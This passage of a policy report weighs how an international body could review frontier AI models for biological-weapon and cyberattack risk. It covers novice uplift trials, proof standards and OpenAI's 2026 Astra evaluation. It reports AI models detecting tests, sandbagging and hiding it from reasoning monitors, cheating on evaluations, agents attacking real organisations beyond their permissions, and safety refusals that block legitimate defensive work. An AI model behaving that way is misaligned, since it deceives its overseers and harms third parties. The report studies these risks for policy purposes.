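Such a rule is easier to apply to cyberattacks than to weapons, where the test itself can be dangerous. Canada's institute explains why in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department, ISED. A good test of whether a model can help make weapons may need detailed questions and answers on how to make them, so evaluators should not publish it. The institute distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and the developers, who may need full details to fix a weakness. Evaluators who withhold a dataset should describe how they built and checked it, and perhaps supply invented examples. Even harmless tests need some secrecy, because developers may train later models on published questions, and the scores then mean little.

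*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that Britain and the United States should share some kinds of information with the other members, withhold some and decide on the rest case by case. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, recommends sharing biological test information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe.

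The Canadian institute counts the network's members among the bodies evaluators could trust with sensitive findings. But an international reviewer might have many more members, including governments that suspect one another of running weapons programmes. To avoid sharing sensitive findings with them, two national laboratories could test the same model on separate secret tasks and send the reviewer only their verdicts. Matching verdicts would be fairly good evidence, but if the verdicts differed, the reviewer would need to find out why. The three institutes in the 2024 exercise explained their arithmetic scores only by exchanging code and logs, the material states would be least willing to hand over. The reviewer could ask for a third laboratory's verdict or treat the model as dangerous until the two agreed, and the treaty would have to specify which.

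### Models that recognise a test

Keeping tests secret doesn't help if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science backed by more than 30 countries, warned that models were learning to distinguish tests from real use, according to a piece of the same title by Fattahi (2026). CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that UK AISI has found that models can deliberately underperform when prompted to. This is evidence that models can hide their skills, but not that they choose to do so unprompted.

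In April 2026, UK AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to keep it from affecting or learning about anything outside. The agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such an agent could easily conclude that it is being tested.

The institutes have several partial solutions. After the 2025 exercise, they recommended more realistic tasks and tools, so that models are less likely to notice that they are being tested. NAAIMES tells evaluators to read a model's transcripts, report any remarks suggesting that it suspects a test, and discuss how this affects the result. It also acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this remains an open research problem. UK AISI has used an "auditing game", an experiment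 in which investigators look for models that are hiding their abilities, to test ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance.

Realistic tests can put real people at risk, however. Seah and colleagues used simulated tools in the fraud tests, which made the tasks less lifelike but kept the agents from affecting real people. This precaution guards against incidents like UK AISI's in July 2026, when agents under test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute has since tightened the security of its test environment. But the more completely testers cut an agent off from the world, the more clues it may have that its surroundings are artificial.

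Models can also score too high by cheating. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. NAAIMES gives examples such as looking up answers online or finding solution files that testers left behind. It advises evaluators to cut off internet access where a task doesn't need it and to search transcripts for shortcuts. Such cheating usually leaves traces that a reader can find, whereas a model that holds back may leave only what looks like an ordinary failure. Once a reviewer has checked for cheating, it can therefore trust a high score more than a low one, so a test gives it better grounds for stopping a model than for clearing it.

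## Help with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons

Most hazard lists treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one item, CBRN. The label is useful to armies and rescue services, which need much the same training and protective equipment for all four. It is less useful in a reviewer's mandate, because a model makes an attack more likely only if it removes whatever was stopping the attacker, and the obstacles differ for each type of weapon.

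### Four weapons, four obstacles

| Weapon | Main obstacle | What a model could add | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Material: enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large plants can make | Little for a group without the material, more for a state that has it | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count the material |
| Radiological | Material: a strong radioactive source | Little | The IAEA advises states on guarding sources, but no treaty bans the weapons |
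| Chemical | Material and skill: ingredients that states control, and people who can handle them | Advice that otherwise takes a trained chemist | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects factories |
| Biological | Skill: laboratory work that people learn mostly by practice | Expert advice, help when experiments fail, and new designs | No inspectorate |

AI models cannot supply plutonium, and IAEA inspectors already check for missing material by comparing what a plant has declared with what it holds. This reveals a shortfall whether or not the thieves used AI, so a reviewer of AI models would add little protection against terrorists. A reviewer could matter more in the case of a government that already has the material and wants a better weapon, but only nuclear-armed states can test whether a model would help with that.

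Whether to include chemical weapons is harder to decide. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained chemists, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. That death toll is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths, and the gas stayed in one city. A chemical attack would usually fail the cross-border criterion too, unless the attackers used a model from abroad.

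Biological weapons meet both criteria most clearly, because a contagious pathogen multiplies and spreads across borders. International oversight is also weakest for these weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has 189 members, according to The Washington Times (2025), but nobody inspects members' laboratories. An international reviewer would therefore fill a gap in biology, whereas it would work alongside existing inspectors in the nuclear and chemical cases.

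Amodei, Anthropic's head, draws the line in the same place. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he wants American law to require outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He leaves out chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published the same month also names only biological weapons, although the company's own thresholds still cover chemical ones. A treaty would lose little by leaving out nuclear and radiological weapons. Leaving out chemical weapons is harder to justify, because testers can use many of the same methods for chemistry as for biology, and an existing inspectorate could use the results.

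### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

If skill is the obstacle in biology, the way to measure a model's contribution is to put unskilled people in a laboratory. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did this in the summer of 2025, in the largest public trial of its kind to date. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

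The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet with every known AI tool blocked. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the volunteers worked on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no teacher or written protocol. The three central tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

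The trial found no benefit from models on its main measure, which was finishing all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The model group did better on most of the less demanding measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. Across the four tasks after the introductory one, the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

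After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues decided to pool all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models of mid-2025 might therefore have slightly hindered the average novice or made success two and a half times as likely, but they very probably did not make it five times as likely.

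The logs give some idea of what went wrong. Models often proposed incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and novices could not recognise the errors. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which would make sense if the hard part has to be learned by watching someone do it.

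The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, helped fund the trial and was consulted on parts of the design. It had no authority over the work, and the blinding and advance registration would have made it difficult to arrange a result that suited the developers. The bigger limitation is that volunteers did the steps separately and did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, as an attacker would.

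The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and practised forecasters how a given uplift would change the chance of an actual attack. Their answers, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, imply that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Nobody can check this figure, and the same forecasters had expected 27% of the model group to finish. But it is one of very few attempts to estimate harm from a laboratory score, and a treaty that sets a threshold for uplift will rely on such an estimate even if its drafters don't state it.

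### Fourfold on paper

Results are much more alarming on tests that use questions instead of laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in the virology laboratory, and METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. This result dates from early 2025, before Active Site had recruited anyone.

A good score for a model tested alone does not show that a person could make use of the model. Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities therefore gave the questions to people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten of the participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 were from science and engineering.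 Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had no AI help and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were evidently not getting the best answers the models could give. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

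The two studies used largely the same generation of models. Active Site's volunteers had Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5; GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the study's last weeks. Zhang and colleagues mainly offered o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4. So models of roughly equal ability gave an uplift of about four in tasks done on paper and about one and a half in the laboratory, and only the first is clearly above one.

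If a treaty sets a threshold of "a twofold uplift for novices" but does not specify the test, the models of 2025 are well above it by one method and probably below it by the other. The laboratory trial is the better guide to what an attacker could do, but it takes months, and Active Site published its results half a year after its last session. A reviewer could not hold every new model for that long. It would have to use question tests to decide which models deserve attention, and laboratory trials, perhaps once a year, to check how well the question scores predict laboratory results.

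### What has changed since 2025

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and by December 2026 the models they tested were several generations old. Later evidence suggests a greater risk, though nobody has repeated the trial at that scale.

OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 propose changes to a routine method of copying DNA and then revise them based on laboratory results. After several rounds, the method was 79 times as efficient. That figure can't be compared with Active Site's 1.42, because it measures the yield of a procedure, not the proportion of beginners who succeed at one. But the procedure is part of molecular cloning, the area in which the volunteers' models had kept giving them wrong sequences.

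In more recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute, models answered biology questions better than before but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, from start to finish (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, October 2026). If the finding holds, part of the 2025 obstacle remains. That part is a gap in knowledge, though, and models have been closing such gaps quickly. The need for practical laboratory skill may last longer, at least until robot-run laboratories are easy to hire.

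A more serious gap in the evidence is that both studies tested novices. Hong and colleagues point out that an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a sharper question, so the same model may help experts more, even though they need less help. In practice, the people who have worried developers so far were not beginners. In September 2026, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reported that the company had blocked the accounts.

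Anthropic decided which users were worrying by looking at the science, such as whether the pathogen could cause a pandemic, and at the users, such as their location and whether they were hiding their identity. *Trump-Xi Summit*, by a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains that this is hard because the same tools serve medicine and weapons, so their use reveals almost nothing about purpose. In one case, Claude supplied the information because the research was about attenuation, the weakening of a pathogen, which is used to make many vaccines. The filters did not stop the response.

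A reviewer can test how much a model helps a novice and, with more effort, how much it helps a trained biologist, but it can't test whether a trained biologist using the model means well. Its mandate should therefore cover the model's ability and leave suspicious users to the developer and the police.

### When nobody can rule it out

Developers had to act before any of this evidence was available. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It had been able to clearly rule out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, although it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. One reason was its own trial, in which people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high with the model as without. Zhang and colleagues note that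 such trials had only 8 to 10 participants. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry while saying that it had no definitive evidence.

Other companies followed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 safety report which found that several frontier developers had added restrictions because they "could not rule out" that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. That phrase has become the working standard of proof in this field, although no one negotiated it.

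These decisions were voluntary. An article in Lawfare notes that one developer's caution does not bind the others, some of which reach the same abilities within months. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, calls on governments to set clear triggers for action before a crisis. Could "cannot rule out" be such a trigger?

Taken literally, it would catch everything. Testers can put a limit on a danger but can't prove that it is absent. Say that n volunteers attempt a dangerous task with a model's help and all of them fail. The highest success rate p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence, satisfies

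(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which for small p gives roughly p = 3/n. With 77 volunteers, the size of Active Site's model group, p is 3.8%. Even if every one of them had failed, the trial could not have ruled out that about one novice in 26 would succeed. Getting the figure below 1% would take about 300 volunteers.

The clause therefore needs to state how large an uplift must be ruled out, because that number decides the outcome. The range on Active Site's pooled estimate ends at 2.62, so a reviewer could rule out a fivefold uplift from the models of mid-2025 but not a twofold one. On the same evidence, these models would be cleared under a fivefold threshold and stopped under a twofold one, even if everyone involved were careful and honest.

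The "cannot rule out" standard also gives developers a reason to pay for larger trials, such as one with 300 volunteers, because the wide ranges from small trials make it harder to rule out danger. Under a "has been shown" standard, a reviewer would have to prove that a model is dangerous, so the developer would gain from running small, inconclusive trials or none at all. This advantage partly makes up for the models that the "cannot rule out" standard catches unnecessarily.

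But this works only where a test exists. No ordinary developer could rule out help with nuclear weapons, so every frontier model would trigger the clause. A mandate that applies a single standard of proof to all of CBRN would therefore fail on nuclear weapons. In biology, the standard becomes less useful over time. Once no leading developer can rule out help to novices, it no longer distinguishes one frontier model from another, and the reviewer needs a higher threshold, such as Anthropic's for new weapons.

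The evidence required should also depend on what a finding would trigger. Filters, access checks and a notice to other governments are a small burden compared with an epidemic, and a developer can remove the filters if later evidence is reassuring, so it is reasonable to require them whenever the danger can't be ruled out. A ban on release should require positive evidence of danger, such as a laboratory trial in which the whole estimated range lies above the agreed uplift. Open-weight models don't fit this scheme, because users can remove the filters once they have the file. Requiring safeguards for these models therefore comes close to banning their publication. Governments that rely on them, and companies like Hugging Face, would object, and a treaty that left the point vague would only postpone the dispute until the first case.

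### Models that only do biology

All of this concerns general-purpose models, which answer questions in ordinary language. Biologists also use specialised design models, which learn from protein structures or genetic sequences and propose new ones. While language models mainly help people do what experts can already do, design models may help experts make something that does not exist in nature. Design models therefore make the worst case more severe, but they do little for beginners, who couldn't build the designs.

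AI design is moving from proteins to whole viruses. Shortly before Lewis (2026) wrote *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, American researchers used AI to design new viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria such as E. coli, and doctors may one day want them as a treatment, but they are why calls for an agreement grew louder that summer.

Most of the rules described so far would not cover the models behind such work. The EU's Code of Practice covers only general-purpose models, and design models fall far below the computing threshold in California's law. EvolutionaryScale reported that training ESM3, its 2024 protein model, took about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold and a tenth of the European one. A 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.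 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The remaining measures are mostly voluntary. In 2024 more than 90 biologists and other scientists, many of whom use AI to design proteins, signed an agreement meant to keep their research from exposing the world to serious harm (OODA Loop's *Dozens of Top Scientists Sign Effort to Prevent A.I. Bioweapons*). The agreement binds only its signatories, who presumably were not the people likely to cause such harm.

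An international reviewer that copied the usual scope, "general-purpose models", would have no say over design models. Adding them would create other difficulties. University groups build many of them and publish the weights, and a trial with novices would find nothing, because novices can't use them. Testers would have to check whether a model's designs work, and the only sure way to do that is to make them. No reviewer should do this with a dangerous pathogen, so testers would have to use harmless relatives and infer whether the dangerous designs would work.

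A simpler partial answer is that a reviewer could test every frontier model with the best public design tools attached. This would at least catch cases where a general-purpose model and a design model together do what neither does alone. A general-purpose agent can operate specialised software, including design models, and supply the expertise the user lacks. Hong and colleagues name such tools among the reasons their estimate may be too low for the future.

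States can also control the next step, when somebody orders the DNA needed to make a design. In June 2026 the heads of leading AI companies asked the US Congress for safeguards on the sale of synthetic DNA and RNA. Two senators had introduced a bill there in February, according to Fortune (2026). Screening orders works the same whether the design came from a design model, a language model or a person with a textbook. Synthetic DNA is biology's closest equivalent to a material that inspectors can count, but a sequence is far easier to copy than plutonium, and an attacker will look for a seller in a country that doesn't screen.

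### Amodei's narrow ban

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that the Security Council ban AI for biological weapons, as an example of a narrow agreement that every country could support. His second proposal, according to Xinhua, was for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess models and check one another's commitments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, reports that Amodei thought the two main risks of AI, misuse and loss of control, were too serious to leave to economic or technology ministries.

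Three weeks earlier James Lewis, a security analyst writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, had called such agreements "disconnected from reality". Lewis wrote before Amodei's speech, but his argument applies to the proposal.

Lewis thinks that arms control needs a shared fear. The Cuban missile crisis created that fear for nuclear weapons, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. China has expressed concern about AI weapons but seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing, and it might enter talks mainly to slow the United States down. Lewis recalls that in earlier arms talks China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Every additional participant makes agreement harder, so the United Nations is the wrong place to begin.

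Then there is verification. Equipment for brewing beer can also produce biological weapons, and negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries. Lewis's cautionary tale is the pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the United States bombed in 1998 on the strength of satellite images and soil samples. (Washington had in fact suspected a nerve agent, but the point about judging a factory from a distance stands.)

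Lewis considers biological weapons easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. AI makes it easier to design better ones but does not change those drawbacks.

The last point is the weakest. Lewis says that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. That leaves out the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, and Japan's use of plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. The claim that these weapons are "easy to make" also fits badly with a trial in which about one novice in 17 completed a simplified version of a few steps. If making them is hard, a model that makes it easier does make a difference. Unpredictability deters governments, as NTI agrees, because a weapon that acts slowly and may spread back to the side that used it is of little military use. But Amodei's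 example was bioterrorists, and unpredictability does much less to deter a sect that wants the world to end.

Lewis underrates the protocol that Washington and Beijing have planned against terrorists' use of advanced models as a sign of shared fear. A ban on help with biological weapons would not require anyone to pause development, so China's confidence that it can manage without a pause would not prevent an agreement. Companies in these two countries build most frontier models, so the two could begin alone. This would address the concern about too many participants, but it would again exclude the countries that signed the September call from the negotiations.

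Lewis's point about verification is stronger, and a ban has the further problem that much of it already exists. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits its members from developing these weapons with or without AI, and American law has made it a crime for private persons since 1989, with a penalty of up to life in prison. A new rule against using AI for this purpose would add almost nothing. A duty on states to make sure that the models their companies release do not give such help would be new, but it would be meaningless unless someone tested the models. Amodei's first proposal therefore depends on the second. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports the two together: no AI-built biological weapons, and a way to verify what models can do. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from the same month, puts coordination with authoritarian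 governments last of three steps and calls the difficulty of verifying compliance a serious challenge.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*). Fluegel (2025), at the Carnegie Endowment, called the announcement unexpected, and The Trench, a site on chemical and biological disarmament, found it short of detail. The Georgetown article argues that software can't create a verification regime that the convention's members have never agreed to, though it could help them collect and compare the information they already exchange.

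That plan would use AI to monitor laboratories rather than monitor AI itself, as a reviewer would, but both would serve the convention. The plan also gives Washington a reason to take part that the broader proposals lack. The administration opposes any new international body for AI, but it has offered to lead enforcement of the convention. Lewis also prefers to ask how existing agreements such as the convention should be supplemented. The administration and Lewis are therefore more likely to support a duty to test models for help with biological weapons if it is written as a supplement to the convention than if it is given to a new institution.

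Suspicion between the two powers could still defeat it. NTI argues that leaders tend to assume the worst about ambiguous behaviour, so if the United States pursues superiority in AI and shuts China out, China may question American intentions in biology too, and prepare accordingly. Sharing test results would help a little, because each side could see what the other's commercial models can do and what safeguards they have. Neither side would learn anything about models the other government runs in its own closed laboratories. The convention's members have had the same uncertainty about one another's laboratories since 1975.

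## Cyberattacks: how OpenAI judged its Astra model in 2026

An international reviewer could judge the risk of cyberattacks much faster than that of biological weapons, because cyber tests need neither volunteers nor a laboratory. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took less than four weeks to reach a verdict on its own model, Astra. It is less clear what anyone outside the company should have been able to do about that verdict.

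### From a warning to a release in 27 days

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. Its staff had come to this conclusion the night before, after testing the unreleased model for a few days. A Critical model can find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

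OpenAI told the US government that it would delay the release. A White House official called this voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of new security rules, such as those requiring isolated test environments and tight limits on network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, because criminals might misuse the model after release and the model might attack somebody by itself during training or testing, as other OpenAI agents had done to Hugging Face in July. In August the second danger was more immediate, and a reviewer whose mandate covered only releases would have had no authority over it.

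On 18 August OpenAI said that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. If the new monitoring raises its most serious alarm, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. On 28 August the company restarted a large run after deciding for itself that the new precautions were good enough. A reviewer with a say over that restart would have needed to inspect OpenAI's research computers and security logs, which is far more intrusive than testing a finished model. Governments might accept such inspections only after a warning like the one of 7 August.

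On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The release began two days later. The US government had reviewed Astra beforehand under a voluntary scheme that can give officials up to 30 days with a model. The White House doesn't plan to publish the scheme's rules, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

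An American executive order of 2 June bars mandatory licensing of AI models, and a White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". Dual-key approval needs a national regulator with the power to approve releases, and the United States doesn't have one. Yet in June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced the models off the market. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, to government-approved partners, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported. The government can evidently hold up a release when it wants to, and has refused only to bind itself to a published rule.

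### What the testers measured

Most of the evidence on Astra came from OpenAI's own tests, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The system card also includes cyber results from one outside tester, the security company Irregular, which published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* as well. OpenAI and Irregular both compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest earlier model.

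| Test | Tester | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | Turn 41 known browser flaws into attacks | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, newer flaws | OpenAI | The same with 20 flaws published from June to August 2026 | 39% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | OpenAI | Turn 869 known flaws into working attacks | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | Break software like that used inside OpenAI, mostly through zero-days | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
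| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Attack current software and devices, with no planted flaw | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Complete attacks that have many stages | 59% | 27% |

The perfect score is the least informative of these numbers, because Astra may have learned about those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to use the flaw testers had given it, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. Astra still scored about seven times as high as Sol on the newer flaws, which became public after Astra's training data ended.

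Two long experiments were closer to what the threshold describes. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and the core of an operating system to attack, both widely used and hardened, and offered no hints. Astra could search the web and direct up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had escaped the browser's protections and could run its own code, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the official release's defences. Astra needed 12 more hours to beat the official release. In the other experiment, it gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

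Irregular's results were less dramatic. Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and databases, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. It took over one browser's JavaScript engine, but only in a test where the sandbox that normally contains such an attack was switched off. Irregular tested Astra without internet access, which may explain part of the difference. The seven failures are also weak evidence that Astra can't solve such challenges, since a model that solves them a third of the time could plausibly fail all seven.

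Whether Astra met the threshold depends partly on how many systems count as "many". OpenAI describes full success against two, and people could argue about whether a web browser is a "critical" system. A developer reluctant to give its model the higher rating could have rated Astra High on the same evidence. OpenAI applied the stricter reading to itself, but a treaty can't rely on other developers to do the same. It would need to specify a number, such as two of five named programs, and somebody would have to update the list as the programs' makers improve them.

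To check OpenAI's verdict, a reviewer would have needed the model without its safeguards, days of computing time, experts able to tell a real product from a weakened build, and access to Astra's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested Astra's behaviour and how easy it is to monitor, reported that up to 80% of the summaries of its reasoning were missing on long simulated attacks. Seeing the full reasoning would help, but Astra can control what it writes there. When OpenAI told it to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning noticed in fewer than 11% of cases, whereas the same monitor caught Sol nearly every time.

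Other developers' models are improving quickly too. UK AISI tracks the length of cyber task that models can complete with 80% reliability. In February it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with 8 months in its estimate three months earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The faster rate means almost sixfold growth in a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, and in May UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks.

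Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, had cyber skills similar to those of a closed Anthropic model from February. If the gap stays at the four to seven months that UK AISI measured in July, a model with Astra's skills will become available for anyone to download sometime between January and April 2027, and OpenAI's safeguards won't apply to it. UK AISI cautions that open-weight developers may not match the most recent jumps in capability so quickly.

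### A skill that defenders and spies also want

OpenAI planned to offer Astra on ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans within days of the launch, with some of its abilities restricted. This ordinary version reviews code and repairs flaws, but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are small attacks that show a flaw is real. Security teams write these exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, but criminals also write them to break into systems. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests for such exploits, while Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders, completed 92%. OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

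Judging the release therefore means judging the safeguards as well as the model. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that testers had disguised with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol, and four private testing firms found no jailbreak that OpenAI counted as serious. Those are good results, but safeguards have failed before. The Decoder reported that in the spring, British testers needed only six hours to develop a single jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried on GPT-5.5.

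A reviewer would also have to consider who gets which version. OpenAI restricts Daybreak access in countries it considers high-risk. A hospital in one of those countries may run the same browser as a hospital in Ohio, and its attackers may have other tools. That country's government could reasonably refuse to approve Astra unless its own defenders could use the full version. The reviewer couldn't settle that dispute with a list of hazards, because the dispute is about how to share a useful tool.

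Governments also want to use this skill to attack. Nearly all of them have renounced biological weapons, but no treaty bans hacking, and the powers that would have to agree to a reviewer do it themselves. In 2017 North Korean hackers released WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted about a third of England's health trusts. It relied on an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to report a newly found flaw to the software's makers or keep it for its own use. China requires companies to tell the government about new flaws in their products within two days.

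A reviewer that tested models as OpenAI did would produce working zero-days, and its staff would come from governments that want them. If its mandate included cyberattacks, it would need a rule that it report every flaw directly to the software's makers and to no member state. Some governments would doubt that the staff obeyed this rule and would have no obvious way to check, which is another reason to leave the most sensitive tests to national laboratories.

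Most cyberattacks are also far too small for a body concerned with catastrophes. The costliest on record is probably NotPetya, which Russian military hackers hid in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program in 2017. It spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate. That is far below the hundreds of billions of dollars at which OpenAI counts harm as severe. California's $1 billion threshold would include NotPetya, but also some large crimes that national police forces already handle.

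### "Critical infrastructure" and the PHP flaws

Drafters often try to exclude ordinary crime by limiting the hazard to attacks on "critical infrastructure", but countries disagree about what that includes. The United States recognises 16 sectors, one of which covers casinos, stadiums and shopping centres. The EU's 2022 directive on critical entities lists 11, including space but not stadiums. China's 2021 regulation covers sectors such as energy, finance and the defence industry, plus any other network whose failure could seriously harm national security or the public interest. If a treaty left the definition to its members, each could widen or narrow the reviewer's mandate by changing its own law.

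The phrase also directs attention to the wrong software. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

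No list of critical infrastructure sectors includes the programming language PHP, although organisations in most of those sectors have websites that may depend on it. A tester who took "critical infrastructure" literally would check whether a model can attack power grids and water pumps, but would learn little about whether it can find the next flaw in a language like PHP. Even attacks on industrial machinery usually begin with ordinary software. The Decoder noted that in the British institute's simulation of an industrial plant, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the office computers that come before the control system.

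A treaty could define the target by how many people depend on it. For example, the definition could cover any software or service whose failure would interrupt healthcare, power, water, payments or communications for a million people in at least two countries. A casino would not qualify. PHP probably would, and the encryption in which Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in December 2026 might. States would still argue about the threshold of a million, but they would have a common number to negotiate.

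### A threshold on ability or on damage

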